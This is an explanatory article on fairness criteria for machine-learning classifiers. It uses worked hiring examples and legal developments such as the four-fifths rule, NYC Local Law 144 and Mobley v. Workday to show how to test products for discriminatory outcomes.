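# Fairness criteria for machine-learning classifiers and how to test products for discriminatory outcomes

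## What a fairness test of a classifier measures

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. Employers use classifiers to screen job applications, welfare agencies use them to pick out claims for investigation, and border agencies use them to match faces to passport photographs. A fairness test compares a classifier's results across sensitive groups, meaning people who share a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. American researchers argued over definitions of a fair test in the 1960s and 1970s, around the time of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The argument then largely lapsed until around 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Researchers have since proposed dozens of definitions of fairness, most of which build on the same few counts.

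### From a person's data to a decision

Most classifiers work in two steps. They first turn a person's data into a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely some outcome is. They then compare the score with a fixed cut-off, called a threshold, to make the decision.

Suppose a hiring screen has two inputs, an applicant's years of experience and her mark on a ten-point test. It multiplies each by a weight, adds a fixed starting value, and squeezes the total t into the range from 0 to 1:

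t = −4 + 0.3 × years + 0.5 × mark

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

An applicant with four years of experience and a mark of 7 has t = 0.7 and a score of about 0.67. The screen selects her if the threshold is 0.5 but rejects her if it is 0.7. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them until the scores fit the outcomes of past cases as closely as possible. The employer or the developer chooses the threshold. Raising it turns away more good applicants and lowering it lets through more bad ones, so some mistakes remain at any threshold unless the scores perfectly separate good applicants from bad ones. The same scheme applies when an employer asks a large language model to score résumés from 1 to 100 and interviews everyone above a cut-off.

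### Counting the right and wrong decisions

To check whether a classifier's predictions are right, a reviewer compares them with labels, which are the recorded outcomes. A label might be "qualified" or "not qualified" in hiring, and "repaid" or "defaulted" in lending. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is positive.

A positive prediction means that the classifier selects or flags the person, whether or not that outcome is desirable. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, give the example of a program that predicts whether a parolee will commit a new crime, where the "positive" outcome is the one nobody wants. In a hiring screen a positive prediction brings an interview, and in a fraud detector it brings an investigation. A reviewer has to know which kind of product is being tested before reading any figures, because a high rate of positive predictions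 favours a group in hiring but burdens it in fraud detection. A false positive in hiring gives an unqualified person an interview, which mostly wastes some of the employer's time, while one in fraud detection puts an innocent claimant under investigation.

A classifier with two possible predictions and two possible labels has four kinds of result, and a confusion matrix is a table of how often each occurs. A positive prediction is a true positive if the person's label is positive and a false positive if it is negative. A negative prediction is a true negative if the person's label is negative and a false negative if it is positive.

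The confusion matrix below is for an invented hiring screen, with a column for each of two groups of 1,000 applicants. In group A, 500 applicants are qualified, a base rate of 50%, and in group B, 300 are, a base rate of 30%.

| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (true positives) | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified and rejected (false negatives) | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified and selected (false positives) | 100 | 140 |
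| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 400 | 560 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

People can judge whether this screen is fair by making different comparisons. One person might start with the total selected, 500 in group A and 380 in group B. Another might look only at the qualified people the screen turned away. A manager who has to interview the selected applicants might care most about how many of them are unqualified. The table doesn't determine which of these comparisons should count.

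Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier's quality, does not help here. It is the share of all decisions that match the label, which is 80% overall (1,600 out of 2,000) and 80% within each group. A second screen could treat group A the same way but select only 100 of the 300 qualified applicants in group B and none of the unqualified ones. It would still make 800 correct decisions out of 1,000 in group B, so its accuracy would be 80% in both groups, even though the number of qualified people from group B who get an interview would drop from 240 to 100. This is possible because accuracy counts rejecting a qualified person and selecting an unqualified one as the same mistake. An overall figure can also hide poor performance on a small group. For example, a classifier that is right for 95% of 900 people and for 50% of another 100 has an overall accuracy of 90.5%.

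### Fairness to groups and fairness to individuals

The comparisons above all concern group fairness. The reviewer picks a statistic, computes it separately for each group and looks at the difference. The textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* describes all group criteria this way. Individual fairness instead compares pairs of people and requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly.

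Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned that principle into mathematics. They assume a measure of distance, d(x, y), which states how different two people x and y are for the task at hand, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for a complete one. The classifier gives each person a probability of selection, p(x). It is fair if, for every pair of people,

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

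If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of being selected for an interview may differ by at most ten percentage points. A classifier with an ordinary threshold of 0.5 always selects an applicant who scores 0.51 and never selects one who scores 0.49, which breaks the rule unless the distance between the two is 1, the maximum. Dwork and colleagues therefore work with classifiers that decide partly at random.

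Dwork and colleagues also show how a classifier can produce equal group statistics and still treat individuals unfairly. A firm could select the same share of each group for interviews, but choose carefully in one group and at random in the other. Qualified members of the second group would then lose interviews to unqualified ones. If the people chosen at random did badly, the firm would also have built up a poor track record for their group. Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness leads to nearly equal selection rates only when the two groups have nearly the same distribution under the distance measure.

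Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar two people are, so somebody has to decide, for example, how similar a self-taught programmer is to a graduate. A biased measure produces a biased classifier that passes the test. Dwork and colleagues call choosing the measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Group criteria are much easier to apply to a finished product because they need only counts and a record of who belongs to which group.

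### Unequal treatment and unequal impact

A gap between groups can reflect unequal treatment or unequal impact, which call for different tests. Treatment is unequal if the classifier uses group membership, so that a person would get a different result if she belonged to another group and nothing else about her changed. Impact is unequal if outcomes differ by group, whatever the cause.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models for unequal treatment. The researchers made male and female versions of 2,484 anonymous résumés, with the same work history, education and skills. Every model estimated a higher average salary for the male versions, by between 1% and 3%. Part of that gap came from wording, since the male versions also used phrases such as "technical lead" where the female ones used "people manager". To remove this difference,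 the researchers ran a second test on 300 résumés with matching descriptions, changing only the name, title and pronouns. The male details raised the estimate in three of four models given the role of an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four given the role of a senior personnel expert. This is unequal treatment in the strict sense, but it is smaller and less consistent than the first comparison suggests.

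A system can affect groups unequally even if it isn't sensitive to names. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), a study of European law, gives the example of an electricity company that finds that 5% of customers in a certain group have serious trouble paying. The company then demands a deposit of 1,000 euros from everyone in the group. If most of these customers have dark skin, the rule mainly affects people with dark skin, even if nobody at the company thought about skin colour. European lawyers call this indirect discrimination, meaning a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages people with a protected characteristic.

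In the United States the matching terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which governs employment, prohibits both and applies to AI hiring tools as it does to any other selection procedure, according to the National Law Review. The scope of the disparate impact prohibition is now in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal employment regulator had been reading the disparate impact provisions in an unconstitutional way. It said an unequal effect should create liability only where it strongly suggests intentional discrimination. The following month, Daily Report's legal analysis *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) still urged employers to keep monitoring, arguing that liability for disparate impact would outlast the federal guidelines on measuring it. A reviewer can measure an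 unequal effect under either reading of the law, but the measurement doesn't settle whether the effect is unlawful. *Group Fairness Metrics* warns that the statistical criteria are only very loosely inspired by the legal concepts.

### Why deleting the group column does not close the gap

Researchers call deleting race or sex from a classifier's inputs "fairness through unawareness". This fails to make the classifier fair because other inputs, known as proxies, can stand in for the deleted one.

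Suppose a firm has in the past hired 50% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B, with 1,000 applicants from each. Of group A, 800 live in the north of the city and 200 in the south; for group B the numbers are reversed. Within each group, address made no difference to who got the job. A classifier that knows only the group will score everyone in A at 0.50 and everyone in B at 0.30, so a threshold of 0.40 selects all of A and none of B. If the classifier instead knows only whether an applicant lives in the north or the south, it will score northern applicants at 0.46, because the firm hired 400 from A and 60 from B out of 1,000, and southern applicants at 0.34. The same threshold then selects everyone in the north and nobody in the south, which is 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap between the groups is still 60 percentage points, down from 100, because address predicts past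 hiring only through its correlation with group.

*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MSE 125 course, describes a simulation of 5,000 people in which the gap between two groups' average predictions grew from 0.105 to 0.147 when the model no longer had the group as an input. Some of that increase may have occurred because the second model also lost the input that represented a person's real ability to repay.

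Stand-ins have a long history outside computing. Redlining, the practice of denying financial services to neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of color, used address as a stand-in, often with a plain purpose. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, finds that people use the term "proxy discrimination" in several senses, based variously on statistical dependence, causal effect and intention. The statistical sense is enough for a test of outcomes: an input is a potential stand-in if knowing it improves a guess about someone's group.

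Amazon's résumé screening tool is the best-known case in hiring. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) recounts that gender was not an explicit input, but the tool learned to tell men's résumés from women's using other information in them. Amazon abandoned the tool, which had learned from past hiring dominated by men and marked down terms and experiences more common among women.

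Text contains many stand-ins for protected traits, some of them hard to spot. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from identical profiles under male and female names, then removed the names and neutralised gendered word forms. A simple classifier could still tell which résumés had been written under a woman's name, with an accuracy of 83% for ChatGPT's résumés and 88% for Gemini's, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the signal came from *Fachkraft*, a formally neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. The same method could barely distinguish résumés written under Turkish names from those written under German names. Leininger and colleagues note that a recoverable signal is a precondition for bias and does not prove that any employer's screening uses it.

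In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) also measured the decisions. They wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed at the end. The model Gemini 3 Flash identified gender better as these clues were combined. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.47 from languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity. Across 18 models, résumés with Chinese and Caucasian markers tended to rank highest and those with Malay and Indian markers lowest.

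A robotics club may indicate an applicant's skills as well as his sex, so a model's response to it may not be due to sex alone. But when Tan and colleagues varied only the stated language, for jobs that did not require any particular one, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models they tried. Because the markers were deliberately stereotyped, the experiment shows that models respond to such clues but does not estimate how much discrimination real applicants face.

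Leaving the group out can still be right, and US law requires it for credit scoring. It rules out the most direct form of unequal treatment. But it does not make the product fair, as Japan's quality guideline for machine learning also says, and it may make unfairness harder to fix. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a survey of the field, reports an argument by Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova that openly treating groups differently reduces unequal impact more effectively than indirect methods do, and is easier to reason about. Even when the classifier doesn't use the group, the reviewer needs a record of who belongs to which group to fill in the two columns of the hiring table.

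## Equal selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A classifier meets demographic parity if it selects the same share of people from every group. A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected divided by the number who applied. In the hiring table, the rate is 500 / 1,000 = 50% for group A and 380 / 1,000 = 38% for group B, so the screen does not meet demographic parity. A reviewer can check for parity without knowing who was qualified, which is useful because employers rarely find out how well the people they rejected would have done the job.

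Reviewers express the gap as a difference or as an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

difference = 50% − 38% = 12 percentage points

impact ratio = 38% / 50% = 0.76

The difference and the ratio can suggest different degrees of disparity. Selection rates of 92% and 80% are also 12 points apart, but their ratio is higher, at 0.87. Rates of 2% and 1% are only one point apart, but their ratio is 0.50. The difference shows how many people the gap affects. A 12-point gap amounts to 120 interviews for every 1,000 applicants from group B. The ratio shows how much worse one group's chances are, which matters more when an employer selects very few people.

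An employer could raise the ratio from 0.76 to 0.80 by selecting 20 more applicants from group B (400 against group A's 500) or 25 fewer from group A (380 against 475). The second option would do so without helping anyone in group B.

A screen that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would also fail the test, because it would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.60. The screen in the table has a higher ratio because it wrongly selects more people from group B than from group A. So demographic parity conflicts with accuracy whenever base rates differ. People who favour parity anyway usually doubt the labels, or think the employer should help offset an earlier disadvantage.

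### Comparing people who are alike in a legitimate respect

Conditional demographic parity compares selection rates only among people with the same value of a factor that may legitimately affect the decision, such as the job they applied for or whether they hold a licence that the job requires. The classifier passes if the groups have equal selection rates at every value of that factor.

The best-known illustration comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973 the university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, looked at departments separately, since each department chose its own students. These are the figures for the six largest:

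| Department | Men who applied | Share admitted | Women who applied | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Across the six departments, women have an impact ratio of 0.68. Yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six, and only department A has a ratio below 0.8, with men admitted at the lower rate. The overall gap arises because 51% of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most applicants, while only 7% of the women did. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. One way to remove the effect of where people applied is to apply each sex's admission rate in each department to everyone who applied there. This gives overall rates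 of 39% for men and 43% for women.

This doesn't show that women had an equal chance of graduate study. Bickel and his colleagues concluded that the admissions committees were mostly fair, but that women's earlier education and socialisation had steered them towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Comparing applicants within departments is the right way to judge the committees, but not how the university divided its places among departments, because the comparison holds that division fixed.

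Conditioning on a badly chosen factor can hide a gap completely. For example, the earlier classifier, which uses applicants' addresses, selects 80% of group A and 20% of group B. It still meets conditional parity by address, because both groups have a selection rate of 100% in the north of the city and 0% in the south. A reviewer who conditions on a factor therefore has to explain why it is a legitimate reason for the decision.

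### How equal rates can mislead

Demographic parity doesn't restrict how a classifier chooses people within a group. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this weakness with an example of careful choice in one group and random choice in the other. Suppose the employer in the hiring table selects exactly the 500 qualified applicants from group A, then draws 500 names at random from group B. Both selection rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1.00, but only about 150 of the people drawn from group B will be qualified. About 150 other qualified members of that group would not get interviews, compared with 60 under the original screen.

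The impact ratio also depends on which outcome the reviewer counts. If an employer selects 10% of one group and 7% of another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.70. The rejection rates are 90% and 93%, and their ratio is 0.97. Both calculations are correct, so a vendor could make the disparity look smaller by reporting rejections.

A fraud detector that flags 10% of group A and 7% of group B also gives group B a ratio of 0.70, but here the lower rate favors group B. Comparing the shares not flagged (90% and 93%) would make the gap look trivial, even though members of group A are flagged about 1.4 times as often. Reviewers should choose which outcome to count before they see the results, and report both selection rates alongside the ratio.

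### The four-fifths rule

The cut-off of 0.8 comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, as quoted in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as "evidence of adverse impact". The hiring screen's ratio of 0.76 is below this cut-off.

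The rule helps agencies decide which cases to look at and does not define discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb", and Title VII does not contain the four-fifths threshold. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on few people. If ten people from each group apply and the employer selects five from one and three from the other, the ratio is 0.60, but selecting one more person from the second group would raise it to 0.80. If 100,000 people from each group apply and the employer selects 50% and 42%, the ratio of 0.84 passes, although the employer selects 8,000 fewer people from the second group.

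Under the guidelines, an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact must validate it, which means producing evidence that it suits the job. The evidence can show that scores correlate with job performance, that the test is made up of tasks from the job, or that the test measures a trait the job requires.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

The legal doctrine is older than the guidelines. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a power company that required applicants to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that Title VII prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. In a 1989 case about an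 Alaskan salmon cannery, it added that plaintiffs cannot rely only on the racial make-up of a workforce and must identify the practice that causes the imbalance.

Since Congress amended Title VII in 1991, a case that reaches trial has had three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel describes in its June 2026 memo. The steps apply to the hiring screen as follows.

1. The rejected applicants show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The ratio of 0.76 is evidence of an unequal effect, but they must also tie it to the screen and not, for example, to choices that recruiters made afterwards.
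2. The employer then has to show that the screen is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It might do this by showing that people with higher scores perform better at work.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. With software, the alternative may be another version of the same model, which a developer can search for.

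The impact ratio matters mainly for the first step of the applicants' case. An employer with a ratio of 0.60 can still win by justifying its screen, and one with a ratio of 0.85 can lose if the gap is statistically significant and it has no justification.

### New York City's audit law

Unlike federal law, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their impact ratios. It took effect in July 2023 and covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and must post a summary of the audit and notify applicants. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

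For a tool that selects or classifies people, the auditor computes the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnic category and each combination of the two. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

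Comparing how many people in each group score above the median can miss a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 500 in each group score above the median, for a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 150 of them belong to group A, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the ratio is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues point out that employers who use the same tool often set different thresholds.

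The law lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city adopted this exclusion because results for very small groups are unreliable. But a percentage is a poor way to define a small group. An auditor may leave out a group of 1,900 people in a pool of 100,000 applicants but must report on a group of three in a pool of 100. In practice the exclusion mostly removes Native Americans, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders.

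Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as job seekers might. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Most of the other employers may have been within the law, which applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its use of the tool qualifies. Of 26 firms that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

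Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers with poor results kept them private. Audit firms told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer in New York had removed a report with ratios below 0.8. Employers have a reason to withhold low ratios, since publishing them could help a rejected applicant sue.

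Gerchick and colleagues collected a larger set of 116 audits published by November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This conflicts less with nine in 386 than it seems to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, none from comparisons by sex alone.

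Many of the audits were also unsound. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate. One auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. The law permits artificial "test data" when an employer lacks enough records, but an auditor can't learn anything about the tool from random scores. The law also permits auditors to pool records from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or no data about its own applicants.

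The most common problem was missing information, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have if every applicant of unknown group belonged to it:

lowest rate = selected / (applied + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) / (applied + unknown)

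Suppose an employer selects 450 of the 1,000 applicants known to be from group B (45%) and 50% of those from group A, so the ratio is 0.90. If 300 more applicants did not state their group and all of them belonged to group B, that group's rate could be as low as 450 / 1,300 = 35% if none were selected, or as high as 750 / 1,300 = 58% if all were. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.15. By the same calculation, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share of ratios that could have been below 0.8 fell to 28%.

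The city has done little to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible agency's work between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The agency had received only two complaints, which is unsurprising because job seekers can rarely tell whether an employer used a tool that the law covers. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144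 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### Federal retreat and state rules

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), that made it federal policy to eliminate liability for unequal outcomes, known as disparate-impact liability, "to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing this liability and to reassess their pending cases. It also directed the Attorney General to look for grounds on which federal law might override state disparate-impact rules.

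The Office of Legal Counsel's memo of June 2026 would keep the three steps of a Title VII case but make each much harder for applicants. From the start, they would need strong proof that the practice itself caused the gap. The employer would have to show only that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful", and the memo presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related. Any alternative the applicants propose would have to serve the employer equally well, including on cost. On this reading, the employer in the hiring example might not need evidence that its scores predict performance.

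The memo does not change the statute and binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains. Courts can reject its reasoning, and applicants can still sue. However, the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule may be repealed. The EEOC put the repeal on its regulatory agenda, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

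Several states, by contrast, have restricted how employers use AI. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected characteristics. Colorado passed a law requiring employers that use high-risk AI to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. In March 2026, HR Dive (2026) reported that the law was due to take effect at the end of June. Employers that recruit nationwide therefore still have legal reasons to measure their selection rates, whatever the federal agencies do.

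### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of how these rules apply to AI is a lawsuit against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued in 2023 after employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleged that Workday's screening tools had a disparate impact by race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, so the case also concerns whether a software vendor can be liable for its customers' hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

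In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to pursue the age claim together. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that the same evidence could show whether Workday's system disadvantaged older applicants, regardless of how much weight each employer gave to its recommendations. Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts had held. Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point early.

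In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's employment law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that these claims can cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. Lin held that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers were liable. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had added it without permission.

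None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools produce unequal outcomes. The plaintiffs now want to represent classes that could include millions of applicants. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged does not include applicants' ages.

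Workday also says applicants describe the same rejections and lack of response from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. In its filing, it compares applicants' accounts, not rejection rates. Equally high rejection rates for older applicants at both groups of employers would be evidence against the features being the cause. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

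### The case for and against liability for outcomes

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the civil rights test of whether a screening device measures what the job requires is well suited to software. An AI system can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can explain. A law that prohibited only intentional discrimination would often not apply in such a case. The doctrine also gives employers a reason to examine products that they would otherwise buy on trust.

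The Office of Legal Counsel mainly objects that employers who fear lawsuits may start choosing people by race to even out selection rates, since nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others. The memo's main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the successful candidates by doing so. The office also objects to the cost of validation, and counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for each kind of study.

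Supporters can reply that the law does not hold an employer liable for a gap alone, because the employer can justify its practice. This is correct, but it only partly answers the objection. Defending a justified practice in court is expensive, so some employers may prefer to avoid having a gap at all. How many respond by favouring people by race is an empirical question, and the memo relies on reasoning about incentives and on court cases, not on data about employers' behaviour.

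The memo's alternative also has a weakness when applied to software. Like Amazon's abandoned résumé tool, a classifier trained on past hiring can reproduce old discrimination while looking entirely relevant to the job. If a plausible connection to the job were enough, women rejected by such a tool would probably have to build or find an equally good alternative to win, usually without access to the model or its training data.

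The memo does not cover age discrimination, on the ground that age classifications receive less constitutional scrutiny than racial ones. A court could therefore accept the memo and still let the age claim against Workday go ahead. Employers already have an easier defence against age claims, since they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

Employers who find a gap have limited ways to close it. The 1991 amendments to Title VII prohibit them from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. The employer in the hiring example could not lower the threshold for group B to select 20 more people, but it could change the screen for everyone, for instance by removing an input that has little to do with the job. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral change intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is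 to alter the racial balance. An employer that revises its screen would be wise to record how much the removed input helped predict performance and how it affected the impact ratio.

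## Equal error rates

Demographic parity compares everyone who applied. Other criteria compare only people with the same label, so that a reviewer sets qualified applicants from one group against qualified applicants from the other, and does the same for unqualified ones. They use two rates:

true positive rate = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

false positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

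A hiring screen's true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants it selects, and its false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it selects. A classifier meets equal opportunity if its true positive rate is the same in every group, and equality of false positive rates if its false positive rate is the same in every group. It meets equalized odds if it meets both criteria. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the names "equal opportunity" and "equalized odds".

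The hiring screen has a true positive rate of 400 / 500 = 80% in group A and 240 / 300 = 80% in group B. Its false positive rates are 100 / 500 = 20% and 140 / 700 = 20%. It therefore meets equalized odds exactly, even though its impact ratio of 0.76 fails the four-fifths rule. Qualified applicants have the same chance of an interview in both groups, and so do unqualified ones. Group B has a lower selection rate only because fewer of its members are qualified:

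selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

group A: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

group B: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds never rules out a classifier that makes no mistakes. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a major advantage, because making the classifier more accurate also makes the criterion easier to meet. The employer who chooses carefully in group A and at random in group B violates equalized odds, because the true positive rate is 100% in group A and about 50% in group B.

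Which rate matters more depends on the product. Hardt and colleagues propose equal opportunity for cases where a positive prediction is a benefit, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one. In fraud detection, equal false positive rates matter more because they protect innocent claimants. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) uses the term "equal opportunity" differently, to mean equal false positive rates, so a reviewer should check which formula a source uses.

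### Equal accuracy can hide opposite mistakes

Accuracy parity, which means equal overall accuracy in every group, is a much weaker requirement. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified. A screen that gives interviews to 200 unqualified people in group A and denies them to 200 qualified people in group B, with no other mistakes, is 80% accurate for both groups.

Accuracy is 80% in both groups. But the true positive rate is 100% in group A and 60% in group B, and the false positive rate is 40% in group A and 0% in group B. The screen selects 700 people from group A and 300 from group B, although the groups are equally qualified.

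Equalized odds does not guarantee equal accuracy either. If both groups had a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%, but base rates were 50% in group A and 30% in group B, accuracy would be 85% in group A and 83% in group B. The original hiring screen has equal accuracy only because it correctly classifies 80% of qualified people and 80% of unqualified people, so the share of qualified people in a group does not affect accuracy.

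### Reaching equalized odds after training

Hardt and colleagues worked out how to adjust a finished classifier so that it meets equalized odds, without retraining it. Suppose a different hiring screen predicts well for group A and poorly for group B. The employer begins by computing both error rates for each group at several thresholds:

| Threshold | A: false positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: false positive rate | B: true positive rate |
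|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 50% | 5% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 95% | 40% | 80% |

Each group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Group A's curve lies above group B's because, at any given false positive rate, the screen finds a larger share of the qualified people in group A than in group B.

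Equal opportunity can be met just by setting a separate threshold for each group. A threshold of 0.7 for group A and 0.3 for group B gives both groups a true positive rate of 80%. The false positive rates are then 10% for group A and 40% for group B, so the screen still fails equalized odds.

To meet equalized odds, both groups must be at the same point on the plot. These two curves meet only at the corners, where the screen selects nobody or everybody. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing between thresholds. If the employer draws lots to decide which of two thresholds applies to each member of a group, the group's rates fall on the straight line between the points for those thresholds. The employer can therefore reach any point between the group's curve and the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, as they would be if the scores were random.

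Suppose the employer aims for a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%, which group B already has at a threshold of 0.5. In group A, the employer selects everyone who scores above 0.8 and gives everyone else a 20% chance:

true positive rate = 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 60%

false positive rate = 0% + 0.2 × 100% = 20%

Other targets are possible if they lie under both curves. Hardt and colleagues assign a loss to each kind of mistake and choose the point with the lowest total loss. That point is always on the lower curve, so the group that the score predicts worst sets the limit for everyone. They also prove that if the original score is nearly optimal, the adjusted classifier is nearly as good as any that meets equalized odds.

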